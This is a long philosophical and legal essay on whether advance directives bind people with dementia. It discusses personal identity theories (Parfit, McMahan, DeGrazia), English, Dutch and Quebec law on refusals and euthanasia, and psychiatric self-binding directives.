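Step 1 draws on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. It comes in degrees, and most adults have many direct links to themselves yesterday but few to themselves at six. Parfit called connectedness strong when a person has at least half as many links from one day to the next as nearly everyone ordinarily has. Continuity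 consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she is continuous with the six-year-old if strong connectedness holds from each day to the next throughout the years between. For Parfit, a person's survival consists in psychological continuity, provided that it has the right sort of cause and does not branch into two people.

The difference between the two relations matters for step 2. A patient who has forgotten signing her directive has lost a connection to the signer but may still be continuous with her. DeGrazia, in a note that Persad quotes, suggests that a patient who cannot remember her earlier life would probably still be linked to it by a chain of overlapping memories. The chain breaks only if very little carries over from one day to the next. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, thinks that this eventually happens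 in progressive dementia. He speculates that it happens at roughly the time the patient loses the capacities that make someone a person, such as self-awareness. Margo had probably not reached that point, since she went back to the same picture every day.

### How much continuity a person needs to survive

The identity objection would cover patients like Margo if survival required so much continuity that even moderate dementia ended a person's existence. Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, examined what follows from setting the threshold for continuity at different levels. A high threshold would also apply to everything else that depends on who someone is.

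Suppose a man with a wife and a mortgage develops moderate dementia. If he stops existing partway through the illness, his lender has a claim against his estate, and his house should pass to his heirs even though the patient still lives there. His wife is a widow caring for a stranger who never agreed to marry her. The patient owns nothing, not even the savings the man set aside for his own care. Few people would accept these results in order to free the patient from a directive.

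An objector could reply that the law need not follow the metaphysics. Courts might keep the marriage and the debt in force because that is convenient, whoever the patient really is. But they could then keep the directive in force for the same reason, unless a directive differs from a marriage in some relevant way. One plausible difference is that following the directive may lead to the patient's death, but that is an equally good reason for caution whether or not she is the same person who signed it.

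A low threshold avoids the trouble with debts and marriages, because nearly everyone stays above it until the brain damage is very extensive. Buchanan argued that damage this extensive also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person, so there is no new person whose life has to be weighed against the old one's wishes. He called this a "compromise position" because, on this view, continuity can fail, but the failure doesn't produce a second person with rights of her own. McMahan similarly thinks that there are few real cases, if any, in which one person replaces another in the same body. The most likely case would be brain damage that caused total amnesia and a radical change of character but left the victim able to think and plan.

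### Rights over a successor

If the patient is no longer a person, it is less clear that the ban on disposing of another person's life protects her. Buchanan and Brock use this point in *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity* (2012, first printed in 1989) to defend directives even if we assume the signer has ceased to exist. They agree that a successor who was a person would have a right to run her own affairs, but they think a successor who is not a person lacks that right. In that case, they think the signer has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to the successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the control people have over what happens to their corpses.

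But the successor, unlike a corpse, is conscious. If the two rights were alike, the signer could instruct doctors to withhold pain relief from her successor, or donate her for experiments as people donate their bodies to medical schools. Hardly anyone would carry out those instructions, and even a dog's owner may not torment it. The successor's interests must therefore limit the right. The comparison with property doesn't help us decide whether her interest in staying alive is strong enough to do so.

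Persad gives the signer's right a fuller basis, arguing that people acquire rights over a body by being the first to live in it and by living in it for a long time, and that these rights can outlast them. This would explain why people may refuse to let doctors take their organs after death. To test whether such rights survive when someone else occupies the body, he adapts a story by the philosopher John Perry. A surgeon puts the healthy brain of Julia, whose own body is ruined, into the body of a woman whose brain a stroke has destroyed. In Persad's version, the second woman had explicitly refused to let anyone use her body this way. He thinks she keeps some claim over it even though Julia now lives in it.

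The second woman seems to have a complaint against the surgeon, but it is much harder to believe that others may let Julia die to honor the refusal. Persad acknowledges that his account can justify causing a person's death against her will, and that this is difficult to accept. He also defends a more modest conclusion, which covers only directives that would not cause death, or would cause the death of someone who is no longer a person.

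### Surviving the loss of personhood

DeGrazia rejects the assumption that the signer has ceased to exist. In *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* (DeGrazia, 2003), he describes Ann, who signs a directive at sixty and by seventy is so severely demented that she is no longer a person. Being a person may be a phase of Ann's life, as being a child was, and she did not cease to exist when she became an adult. Her loss of personhood therefore does not prove that Ann at seventy is a different individual from Ann at sixty.

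The conclusion follows only if we add that Ann is essentially a person, meaning that she cannot exist without being one. DeGrazia argues that this is false because newborns lack the self-awareness and ability to plan that make someone a person, so if we were essentially persons, none of us would ever have been a newborn. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Personal Identity Theory*, add that many people would find it reasonable for someone with early dementia to fear the late stages for her own sake. That fear makes sense only if she will still exist then.

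DeGrazia and Millum find two other accounts plausible: that we are living human animals, or that we are beings with the capacity for consciousness. On either account, Ann at seventy is the same individual she was at sixty, because she is the same animal and has been capable of consciousness throughout.

An objector can grant all this and appeal to narrative identity, a person's understanding of herself and her life story. The objector says that a patient with severe dementia no longer has such a story and does not remember or care about the values of the woman who signed the directive, so for practical purposes she might as well be someone else. DeGrazia and Millum reply that this considers the relationship only from the patient's side. The signer recognized the patient as a possible later stage of herself and cared what would happen to her. They think this one-sided relationship is enough.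 If directives required the patient to recognize herself in the signer's story, they would lapse for everyone who can no longer follow such a story, which is one of the conditions directives are meant to plan for.

This is a good reason not to require recognition on both sides. But it does not follow that the signer's recognition gives her authority no matter how much the patient stands to lose.

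### McMahan on prudential concern

McMahan agrees with DeGrazia that the patient is the same individual as the signer, but he thinks the change between them still matters. He holds that we are essentially embodied minds, and that the same individual exists as long as enough of the same brain can support consciousness. However, he denies that being the same individual is enough to justify full prudential concern, the special concern people have for their past and future as their own. He gives the example of a cure for a fatal disease that causes complete amnesia and a radical change of character. McKerlie (2005), in a review essay on McMahan's book *The Ethics of Killing*, explains that McMahan expects us to feel that, before the cure, the patient has no strong interest in the good and bad things that will happen to him after it.

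McMahan measures people's interests from a particular moment, and calls them time-relative interests. The strength of such an interest depends on how much good lies ahead and how strongly the person now is tied to the person who will enjoy it. These ties include memory, intention and character, and the physical continuity of the parts of the brain that support them. A newly diagnosed patient could therefore have a weaker time-relative interest in five pleasant years in late dementia than in one more ordinary year.

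Dementia will take away most of the good the patient could have looked forward to, and McMahan thinks it threatens the patient's interests almost as gravely as death does. He therefore does not infer that the patient should be calm about his diagnosis. But he thinks the patient should dread a particular pain less if it will come in the late stages than if he would suffer it with his mind intact. This discount applies only to self-interest. The patient may care about his demented self on moral grounds as much as he would about another person.

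Parfit thought it rational, but not required, to care less about one's future self when the psychological ties to that self are weak. McMahan thinks this discount is required, because he gives less weight to an infant's present interest in its own adult life for the same reason, and progressive dementia is roughly early development in reverse.

DeGrazia disagrees. He imagines that Ann has always valued the intellectual life but decides that she would want treatment in severe dementia for as long as she seemed contented, and is willing to spend savings on it that would otherwise go to her nephew. "People change and I've always wanted to be happy," she says. McMahan would apparently have to call the strength of her concern irrational. DeGrazia argues that Ann, unlike an infant, is an autonomous adult with a view of her own future, so she can decide how far to identify with her later self. He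 considers McMahan's requirement objectionably paternalistic.

Jaworska finds it odd to make prudential concern a matter of choice. A man who made a stranger's life part of his own life story would not gain a prudential reason to care about the stranger. The charge of paternalism against McMahan also seems too strong, because he can think that Ann overestimates her self-interest and still let her spend the money. But DeGrazia's example shows that McMahan's discount applies to directives for treatment as well as directives against it.

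### Why McMahan sides with the signer, and why critics object

McMahan applies his view to a woman who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. In the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, she signs a directive refusing life-supporting treatment once she is no longer competent. She later develops pneumonia, which penicillin would probably cure. She is contented, does not remember the directive and, when asked, says that she wants to live. Because the ties between the two stages of her life are so weak, McMahan treats the case much like a conflict between two separate people, in which following the directive serves the good of the earlier woman and giving penicillin serves the good of the later one.

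McMahan sides with the signer, even though the treatment is for the later woman. He thinks we owe some respect to the signer's autonomous preference, just as we respect people's wishes about their bodies after death. He does not think the later woman's wish to live cancels that preference, because he regards the preferences of people with dementia as "notoriously arbitrary, whimsical, and ephemeral". That description does not fit someone like Rupina, who has told her caregivers she is afraid of dying.

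His other reasons concern the relative weight of the two goods. He calls the earlier self the "higher self", rational and autonomous, and says her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. The patient can enjoy only a limited range of goods, and the rest of her life will have little unity or development.

McKerlie replies that these limited goods are the only ones the patient can have, and that withholding treatment takes away all of them. He also argues that weak ties should isolate each self from the other. McMahan uses the weakness of the ties to explain why the signer's values do not make death good for the patient. But if the ties are that weak, keeping the patient alive should not do the signer much harm either. Ott (2009) reaches a similar conclusion in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, arguing that a directive loses authority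 as the ties weaken and that, to be consistent, McMahan should not follow the one in this case.

McMahan could answer that people care intensely about things to which they have no prudential ties, such as what happens to their children after they die. The signer's wish about how her life should end might be of that kind, in which case weak ties would not diminish it. I think this answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves the verdict hard to defend. We usually set aside people's wishes about what happens after their death when carrying them out would seriously harm someone who is alive, and McMahan has already said that the patient's interests are almost as separate from the signer's as another person's would be.

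McKerlie suggests that McMahan would do better to argue, much as Franklin-Hall does, that the woman's old goal keeps some force because she never reconsidered it, and that it should be weighed against her newer interests. McMahan would then no longer be treating the case as a conflict between two separate goods, and he would be much closer to Dworkin, who holds that the signer's critical interests are still the patient's own. McKerlie himself would treat a patient who wants to go on living, even if treatment is not in her best interests, because he respects her current will.

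### How vital each self's interest is

Jaworska accepts, for the sake of argument, that the two selves have largely independent interests and that the patient is no longer a person. She denies that the signer should therefore always prevail. She proposes comparing how vital each interest is to the self who has it. Suppose the signer had only a weak preference to die, because she did not want to complicate relations with relatives she cared little about. The patient's interest in staying alive is much more substantial, so it should prevail.

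Jaworska extends this, more controversially, to a signer who has a serious interest in the integrity of her life story, because Jaworska thinks senility can do only limited damage to that story. She adds that the patient's interest is active, because someone now has reason to care, for her own sake, whether it is satisfied.

The proposal can favor the earlier self over the patient. For example, Mr. Amato's old interest in propriety could prevail because helping him dress burdens him very little.

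Survival may not be equally vital to every patient. By McMahan's measure, a patient who remembers almost nothing from one hour to the next has only weak ties to herself a year from now, and so a weaker interest in living through that year. Jaworska considers it controversial to say that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live. The claim is more plausible for Ann at seventy than for Margo, who returned to the same activities every day. If so, Jaworska's case for the patient is strongest in the earlier and middle stages of dementia, when the patient is also most likely to still be a person.

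### Which conclusions depend on identity

Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he conceded that he might have to abandon some of his arguments if it did not. Of these, the argument from autonomy is the most vulnerable. If the signer and the patient were two people, the directive would be an attempt to control someone else's life, which Dworkin called paternalism rather than autonomy. His argument from the patient's own good would also fail, since the signer's critical interests would not be the patient's. If the patient's comfort conflicted with the signer's wish not to burden her family, a doctor could not settle the matter by asking what is best for one person, because the conflict would be between two.

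Dresser used the identity objection, but her conclusion does not depend on it alone. Her other argument, that a surrogate cannot change the past, applies even if the patient is the same person who signed the directive. Jaworska can also defend patients who still have values without claiming that they are different people from the signers. Hawkins can agree that Rupina is the woman who signed the directive and still think antibiotics are best for her.

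Some defenses of directives would also hold if the later self were a different person. Buchanan and Brock's property right and Persad's rights over the body are both meant to apply even if the signer no longer exists. Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, accepts Parfit's view of identity and bases the duty to honor advance refusals on contractual obligation instead. A contract can explain why doctors owe something to the signer. But if the patient is someone else, she never agreed to the contract, and it is hard to see why she should die because of it.

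People rarely dispute directives that apply in a persistent vegetative state. Yet on McMahan's account, a patient in that state has ceased to exist, although her body is alive. If he is right, doctors who follow her directive are carrying out the wishes of someone who no longer exists, and the directive's authority does not depend on her survival.

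## What counts as a change of mind after capacity is lost

If the patient is the same person who signed the directive, she might have changed her mind since. When a competent patient changes her mind, doctors follow the newer decision. But changing one's mind seems to require memory and understanding, and a patient with dementia may have little of either. Her doctors then have to decide whether anything she says or does now revokes the directive.

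A patient can depart from an earlier decision by revoking it, forgetting it, ceasing to care about the reason for it, or acting against it. To revoke a decision, she has to know that she made it and intend to cancel it. Forgetting involves no such intention, so a man who can't remember writing his will has not cancelled it, and the same seems true of a refusal of treatment. A Jehovah's Witness may cease to care about his reason for refusing blood because he has rejected the faith, or because dementia has erased it without his rejecting it. A patient acts against her decision if she holds out her arm for a transfusion she once refused, or pushes away the doctor she once asked to end her life.

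A person can revoke a refusal of treatment, stop believing in the reason for it, or physically resist treatment without doing the other two. Dworkin's competent Jehovah's Witness, who pleads for a blood transfusion and will be appalled by it the next day, revokes his refusal although he still believes in the reason for it. A woman with dementia may push a needle away because it hurts, without having any view about the treatment.

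### Davis on earlier and later wishes

Vogelstein used the example of the blue car to answer John K. Davis, who thinks that others can respect a preference a patient no longer has, just as people can celebrate an event long after it happened.

People have many preferences over a lifetime, so Davis needs a way to choose among them. He uses what he calls a resolution preference, a preference about which of two conflicting preferences others should satisfy. Suppose a woman refuses antibiotics in advance. She expects to want them once she has dementia but wants her refusal to prevail anyway. Years later she does want them, but she can no longer compare the two wishes. When she could compare them, she sided with the refusal, so Davis would have her doctors follow it.

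Davis gives the same explanation of subsequent consent, in which a person agrees to an intervention only after it has happened. For example, a boy fights the dentist, but at twenty he is glad his parents held him still. Because his competence was growing, his resolution preference came later and favored his later wish. Davis therefore favors whichever self could consider both wishes and choose between them, whether earlier or later.

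One objection is that a resolution preference can disappear like any other. The woman with dementia no longer prefers that her refusal take priority, so Davis still has to explain why a past preference binds anyone. He could answer that she never competently replaced it, but that assumes only a competent change of mind counts, which is the point in dispute. His account also covers fewer directives than it appears to, because someone who writes "no antibiotics" without imagining that she might later want them has formed no preference about that conflict.

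A further problem with subsequent consent is that an intervention can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. If a drug made people grateful for having received it, their gratitude would not show that it was right to force it on them. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang argues that if prior consent can make an intervention permissible, later consent sometimes can too. He has in mind cases such as emergency research, where nobody can ask the patient first.

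Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, doubts that either prior or subsequent consent can keep a permission in force once a person tries to withdraw it. She argues that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. If this extends to patients without capacity, it threatens an advance request for euthanasia more than an advance refusal of antibiotics. A doctor needs a struggling patient's permission to touch her in order to give a lethal injection, whereas withholding antibiotics doesn't involve touching her. Any objection to leaving her untreated must therefore rest on something other than her withdrawn consent to being touched.

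### Menzel on eating and changing one's mind

The philosopher Paul Menzel has written about patients whose dementia is more advanced than Margo's. He and M. Colette Chandler-Cramer proposed that competent people should be able to refuse ordinary food and water in advance, in case they develop severe dementia. This proposal is difficult to apply to a patient who opens her mouth when a nurse offers her a spoon.

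Menzel thinks that a patient with severe dementia who opens her mouth when offered food has usually not changed her mind about her directive. The directive concerned a choice between living on with severe dementia and dying sooner, and she would need some grasp of that choice to change her mind about it. Opening her mouth may show that she is hungry or likes the food, or it may be a reflex.

In work with Bonnie Steinbock, he holds that critical interests still exist after a person has stopped experiencing them, but he weighs them against what the patient can still gain from living, so the directive does not always prevail. As the patient loses the ability to remember and look ahead, she has less to gain, and her directive counts for more.

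*Toward a Humane Death with Dementia*, a response to the proposal published by the Hastings Center, objects that respecting the patient's earlier autonomy harms her now. She is frail, may be distressed, and doesn't know why nobody offers her food any more. This objection doesn't depend on her having changed her mind. A hungry person, like a hungry baby, has a claim to food even if she has no opinion about her life as a whole. Shelton and Geppert (2025), in *Clarifying the limits of advance directive in decision-making around food and nutrition*, also reject Menzel's defense of such directives and argue that directives have only limited authority over feeding.

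Menzel's requirement is more plausible when a patient accepts a spoonful of food than when she speaks. Rupina, who refused treatment and now tells her caregivers that she is afraid of dying, may not remember her directive, but it would bring about the very thing she fears. Her statement is not a full revocation, though it comes closer to one than enjoying a meal does. Menzel's weighing also gives a directive the least force in the earlier stages of dementia. People who dread years of contented decline, as Dworkin's Margo did, want their directives to take effect before those years have passed.

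### The tests in English law

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows adults with capacity to refuse a specified treatment in advance. They cannot demand a treatment this way, but doctors must consider such a request when judging the patient's best interests. If a refusal is valid and applies to the treatment, section 26 gives it the same effect as a refusal made at the time by a patient with capacity. Ruck Keene (2026) reports in *Advance Decisions* that a hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after staff fed her artificially for 22 months against her written refusal.

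Under section 25, a refusal can become invalid in three ways:

- The author withdraws it while they have capacity, which they can do without writing anything down.
- The author later signs a lasting power of attorney (the English form of a durable power) that gives someone else authority over the same treatment.
- The author does "anything else clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision."

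Forgetting the refusal is not on this list.

Even a valid refusal may not apply to the patient's situation. Doctors can set it aside if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the patient did not anticipate current circumstances that would have affected the decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a new medication that makes treatment much less burdensome. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Doctors may keep the patient alive while a court resolves any doubt.

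A lawyer might invoke the test of unforeseen circumstances for a patient like Margo, arguing that she never expected to be happy with dementia and would not have refused treatment if she had. Ruck Keene thinks this comes "perilously close" to replacing autonomy with paternalism. The argument seems fair only if she refused treatment because she wrongly expected to be miserable. Even then, the test depends on what her earlier self would have decided with better information, so it gives no independent weight to what she wants now.

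### HE v A Hospital NHS Trust and the loss of a reason

The inconsistency test originated in a High Court case decided before the Act. In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another*, in May 2003, Mr Justice Munby allowed doctors to give blood, if necessary, to a woman known as AE. She had signed a refusal as a Jehovah's Witness but had since turned to Islam. Her refusal rested on the faith that forbade transfusions, so it lapsed when she gave up that faith. The Explanatory Notes describe a similar woman, who converts to Islam, marries a Muslim man and forgets to destroy her old document. Her conduct can show that the refusal is no longer her fixed decision, even though she never formally revoked it.

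Munby also ruled that nobody can make an irrevocable advance directive, and compared the attempt to selling oneself into slavery. People therefore can't insist that their refusal stands until they revoke it in writing. It seems they also can't tell doctors to ignore their later behavior. Ruck Keene describes a 2012 case, *A Local Authority v E*, in which a document contained such an instruction. The judge decided the case on other grounds but would have found the instruction invalid.

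Munby recognized that a refusal can become irrevocable in practice if a patient loses both capacity and any ability to express wishes, because nobody is left who can revoke it. He also raised the harder question of what he called the "twilight" patient, who has lost capacity but can still express wishes to some extent, though he did not need to answer it. AE had changed her faith while competent, so her case does not settle whether a change caused by dementia should count.

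The philosopher Govert den Hartogh thinks it should not. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) quote his comparison with Saul, the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul, in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Saul's old values no longer determine what is good for Paul, because Paul has revoked them. A person with dementia has not revoked her values, which in den Hartogh's words "have only disappeared beyond the horizon." AE resembles Paul, and Margo seems to resemble the person whose values have disappeared.

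Researchers use the term "response shift" for the way people adapt to an illness and come to judge their lives by different standards. Someone who dreaded needing a wheelchair may find that life in one is good. Jongsma (2016) questions whether this explains the changed wishes of people with dementia. She distinguishes choosing new values from losing old ones, and thinks that changes caused by the disease should not override an earlier decision. Wijsbek and Nys similarly argue that people who use wheelchairs can assess their situation, whereas someone with severe dementia cannot.

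Walsh takes the other side in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, observing that clinicians tend to give weight to what patients with dementia want now and arguing that philosophers are wrong to let the earlier preferences decide. The distinction between choosing and losing is also less clear than Jongsma's argument requires. People don't usually choose to fall in love or lose their faith, yet others respect the values they end up with. Even if unchosen changes don't count, many patients have gained something as well as lost something. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who now lives for her family may hold a value of the kind Jaworska describes.

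### What courts make of conduct after capacity is lost

Under the Act, a person needs capacity to withdraw a refusal or to grant a lasting power of attorney, but the clause on inconsistent conduct doesn't mention capacity. *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour* (Christie, 2019) argued that courts should read the requirement into it. Lawyers commonly interpret general words at the end of a list by what the earlier items share, so that "eggs, milk, cream and other foodstuffs" includes butter but not bread. The first two ways of invalidating a refusal both require capacity, so the third, inconsistent conduct, should too. Otherwise a patient's conduct after losing capacity could undo the plans she had made for that situation, which would defeat the purpose of making them.

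Christie admitted that her reading has stark results. A contented patient with treatable cancer might die because of a refusal she no longer understands. Ruck Keene adds that doctors might have to refuse a patient who is begging for treatment. A natural reply to the argument about the list is that Parliament may have acted deliberately when it wrote capacity into the clause on withdrawal and left it out of the clause on conduct.

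The Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who lack capacity, adopted the broader reading in 2021. The case concerned Mrs. W, who was 80 and had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life. She had Alzheimer's disease and an ulcerated stomach tumor that had bled. Her hemoglobin had fallen to about 5 grams per deciliter (12 to 15 is normal), and without a transfusion another bleed would almost certainly kill her. With treatment, she might live another five to ten years. In 2001 she had signed a refusal of other people's blood "under any and all circumstances."

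A geriatrician interviewed her twice in one afternoon. In the first interview, she couldn't recall why she was in the hospital. When he asked whether she would accept blood to save her life, she answered, "in that case I would have it, if it was clean blood," meaning free from diseases. Half an hour later she refused, saying that she would die and had made her peace with Jehovah. He first concluded that she had capacity to refuse. On reflection, he decided that she lacked it and that in the second interview she had been reciting reasons without really holding them.

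In *Re PW*, Poole (2021) held that Mrs. W's refusal of a transfusion was no longer valid and that a transfusion was in her best interests. He reasoned that a patient's words, as well as actions, can be inconsistent with a refusal, even after the patient has lost capacity. The inconsistency must be clear, and courts should not strain to find it. But the refusal must also still be the patient's "fixed" decision, so wavering may be enough to end it.

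Poole relied partly on what Mrs. W had done before the interviews. In 2020 she had given her four children authority over her medical care, except for life-sustaining treatment. She knew they were hostile to her religion, yet she left no instruction about blood. In 2021 she had asked a hospital to remove a mistaken "do not resuscitate" notice from her records, again without mentioning blood.

This evidence is weak. A Jehovah's Witness can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse a transfusion, and Poole recognized that the children's disdain for her faith might explain her silence. Much then depends on the two interviews. Poole gave more weight to the first because she seemed to be thinking rather than repeating set phrases. But devout people often express lifelong beliefs in set phrases, and in the second interview she understood that refusing would kill her.

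He added that even if both interviews had equal weight, the refusal could hardly be her fixed decision. That standard is troubling for people with dementia, because a patient may give different answers only because she can't remember the last conversation, and could lose her refusal as a result. In *Re QQ* (2016), another judge had taken a stricter view of what counts as inconsistency. According to Ruck Keene, the judge thought that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept medication would not have invalidated her refusal, although he had already found that she lacked capacity when she made it.

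When a refusal lapses, doctors decide by the patient's best interests, considering both her past and present wishes rather than simply following her latest words. In *Briggs* (2016), Mr Justice Charles said that a court would also have to consider what the patient loses when others take away her right to decide in advance. The old refusal is therefore no longer binding, but it can still affect the decision.

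### Mrs. Cornel's request for euthanasia

In 2016, the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of Mrs. Cornel, a Dutch teacher. Mrs. Cornel had requested euthanasia in writing, but her wording was very unclear.

In the 2012 version, as Wijsbek and Nys translate it, she wanted euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. The Dutch text, which Pans (2022) reproduces, has *enigszins wilsbekwaam*, which is closer to "somewhat competent to decide." Read literally, the request applied while she still had some capacity. In 2015 she changed the opening to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right," as though she expected to choose the moment herself. Wijsbek and Nys suggest she made the change because a geriatrician had told her about the Royal Dutch Medical Association's rule at the time, which required patients to confirm their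 wish before a doctor acted on it.

Other parts of the document support the opposite conclusion. She wrote that she definitely did not want to live in an institution for people with dementia. She also signed a standard clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request "about which I might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious." An English court would probably consider her later conduct despite such a clause.

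In the nursing home, Mrs. Cornel was anxious, angry and often in tears. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs. Cornel looked bewildered and said that this would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes.

Arends observed Mrs. Cornel for a month and consulted two independent physicians, the family and the treatment team. They agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive were met. On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends did not tell Mrs. Cornel what was going to happen, and slipped a sedative into her coffee to stop her from panicking or resisting. Forty-five minutes later, Mrs. Cornel was still half awake, so Arends injected another dose and then began injecting the drug that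 would put her into a coma. Mrs. Cornel half rose. Her son-in-law gently laid her back, and Arends injected the rest. Arends reported that the patient had resisted physically, but interpreted the movement as a reflex, and an anesthetist later agreed.

The district court in The Hague held that Arends did not have to ask an incompetent patient to confirm her request, since the written document stood in for her present will. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that approach and explained when a doctor may act on a written request from someone with advanced dementia. The doctor must still consider the patient's present state. If it does not match the request, the doctor may have to conclude that her condition is not the one she foresaw, according to the law firm VBK (2020). The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. After the ruling, the Dutch review committees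 (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) amended their code. Their *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* now allows doctors to treat a written declaration as the request when the patient can no longer express her will.

Tolmein (2020), in *Wenn der Todeswunsch widerrufen wird* ("When the death wish is revoked"), criticized the ruling for making euthanasia of people with dementia much easier. His title presupposes that such patients can revoke a wish to die. Wijsbek and Nys think Mrs. Cornel could not revoke hers. She didn't understand what euthanasia was or recognize herself in the mirror, so they see no sense in asking her to confirm the request. They still sympathize with people who feel that killing a conscious woman who doesn't know what is coming "smacks of murder."

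If Mrs. Cornel understood too little to take back her request, she also understood too little to confirm it. Her daily statements that she wanted to die were good evidence that she was miserable, but they could not count as a new request for euthanasia. The case for ending her life therefore has to rest on her directive and her suffering.

Under the Supreme Court's approach, a patient's behavior can be evidence that her situation is not the one she had in mind when she wrote her directive. A doctor who puts a sedative in her coffee so that she won't resist may suppress that evidence. Arends could reply that a frightened patient might struggle against any injection, so a struggle would have shown little. That may be true, but a calm conversation the day before would have carried less risk of confusing fear of the injection with an objection to euthanasia.

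### Quebec's rule on refusal

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 2024. People with a serious and incurable illness can make one while they still have capacity, and describe the symptoms that should lead a clinician to consider carrying it out. Before a clinician does so, the patient must appear to be suffering unbearably. The province's end-of-life law also requires clinicians to respect a patient's refusal after she has lost capacity, even if she doesn't remember her request or understand how to revoke it.

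Such a rule needs a way to distinguish refusal from involuntary movement. Canada's federal Criminal Code has one in a narrower provision, which covers people who have already qualified for an assisted death and lose capacity before the date they arranged. These patients can stop the procedure by showing refusal or resistance through words, sounds or gestures, but involuntary responses to contact do not count. Under that test, Mrs. Cornel's movement would not have stopped the procedure if Arends was right that it was a reflex, though pushing the doctor's hand away might have.

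A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that advance directives for people with dementia are morally problematic because they enforce "the autonomy of the previous stage of the person" (openparliament.ca). Respecting refusals partly answers this worry, since a patient's earlier wishes can then no longer override her open resistance. But a patient who does not realize what the doctor is about to do has no reason to resist, so the rule protects her only if someone gives her a real chance to object.

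### One patient under three sets of rules

A woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease may have left instructions while she was competent. In England, she could have refused antibiotics even if her life was at risk. In the Netherlands or Quebec, she could have requested an assisted death. These jurisdictions have different rules for what happens if she now objects or merely seems content.

| Place and document | She objects to what she signed | She seems content and expresses no view |
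|---|---|---|
| England: refusal of antibiotics | If she clearly asks for treatment, her refusal may lapse, and doctors decide by her best interests | The refusal probably stands, unless she did not foresee her contentment and it would have changed her decision |
| Netherlands: request for euthanasia | The doctor must judge whether her behavior shows that this is not the situation she foresaw | The doctor may not proceed without unbearable suffering |
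| Quebec: request for medical aid in dying | The clinician must respect a refusal | The clinician may not proceed without apparent unbearable suffering |

Margo's contentment therefore protects her from a lethal injection but may not protect her from dying of untreated pneumonia. This is partly because doctors need a stronger justification to kill a patient than to leave her untreated. English law also treats her refusal as though she had made it today, and doctors cannot overrule a competent patient on the grounds that she would enjoy the years she is giving up. Someone who thinks Margo's happiness should count for a great deal will find this hard to accept, since she would lose the same years either way.

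If she objects, the English and Dutch rules leave more to other people's judgment than Quebec's does. An English court has to decide whether her words are clear enough, and a Dutch doctor has to decide what her behavior means. Quebec's clinicians must still recognize a refusal, but they don't have to ask whether she has good reasons for it or would have approved of it when she was competent. Such a rule will sometimes block a request that the person who made it would have stood by, because a frightened patient may refuse anything. That seems acceptable for an assisted death, since the clinician can wait and ask again another day. Waiting is harder when a patient like Mrs. W could bleed to death at any moment and gives a different answer half an hour later.

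## Psychiatric advance directives and self-binding

Unlike people with advanced dementia, most people who write a psychiatric advance directive will recover and be able to judge whether others were right to follow it. Severe bipolar disorder, for example, typically comes in repeated episodes, and people who lose decision-making capacity during one often regain it as they recover.

People who write psychiatric advance directives tend to know more about what they are deciding than people planning for dementia do. A man who has had four manic episodes knows how he behaves in them, which drugs helped and which made him feel worse.

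Both differences make psychiatric directives easier to defend. Carter's objection that Margo did not know what dementia would be like for her hardly applies to the man who has already had four episodes. Most people in a manic episode will also recover, like Dworkin's deranged Jehovah's Witness, so even someone who thinks earlier decisions bind only patients who will recover can accept their directives. Treatment might produce the gratitude that seems to justify it, but it cannot have produced a request the patient made beforehand.

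Psychiatric directives usually mix requests with refusals. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley et al., 2019), a survey of people with bipolar disorder, found that 68% would want to request medication in a directive and the same share would want to refuse a particular drug. A fifth would want to refuse all medication.

A self-binding directive goes further, because the patient who writes it asks others to carry it out even if the patient objects at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. The patient usually consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the patient cannot revoke the directive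 in the circumstances for which it was written.

### How self-binding works, step by step

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven people who had a directive, 13 professionals who had worked with them, and a policy expert. The interviewees described what happens at each stage of the process and where it can go wrong.

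A person writes the directive while well. Under Dutch law, anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can write one in consultation with the professional treating them, and an independent physician must assess their capacity. According to a comparison of three European countries, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, the directive must describe the circumstances that call for involuntary treatment and give specific instructions. It must also set a maximum duration and specify when treatment has to stop.

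The circumstances described in a directive trigger its instructions. One woman's directive called for immediate admission and medication if she developed manic symptoms or if she reduced or stopped her medication. Staff can find out fairly easily whether someone has stopped taking a drug, but mood is harder to judge. Another woman's directive said that a bit of excitement was still acceptable, and she admitted it was difficult to tell when her excitement became hypomanic (mildly manic).

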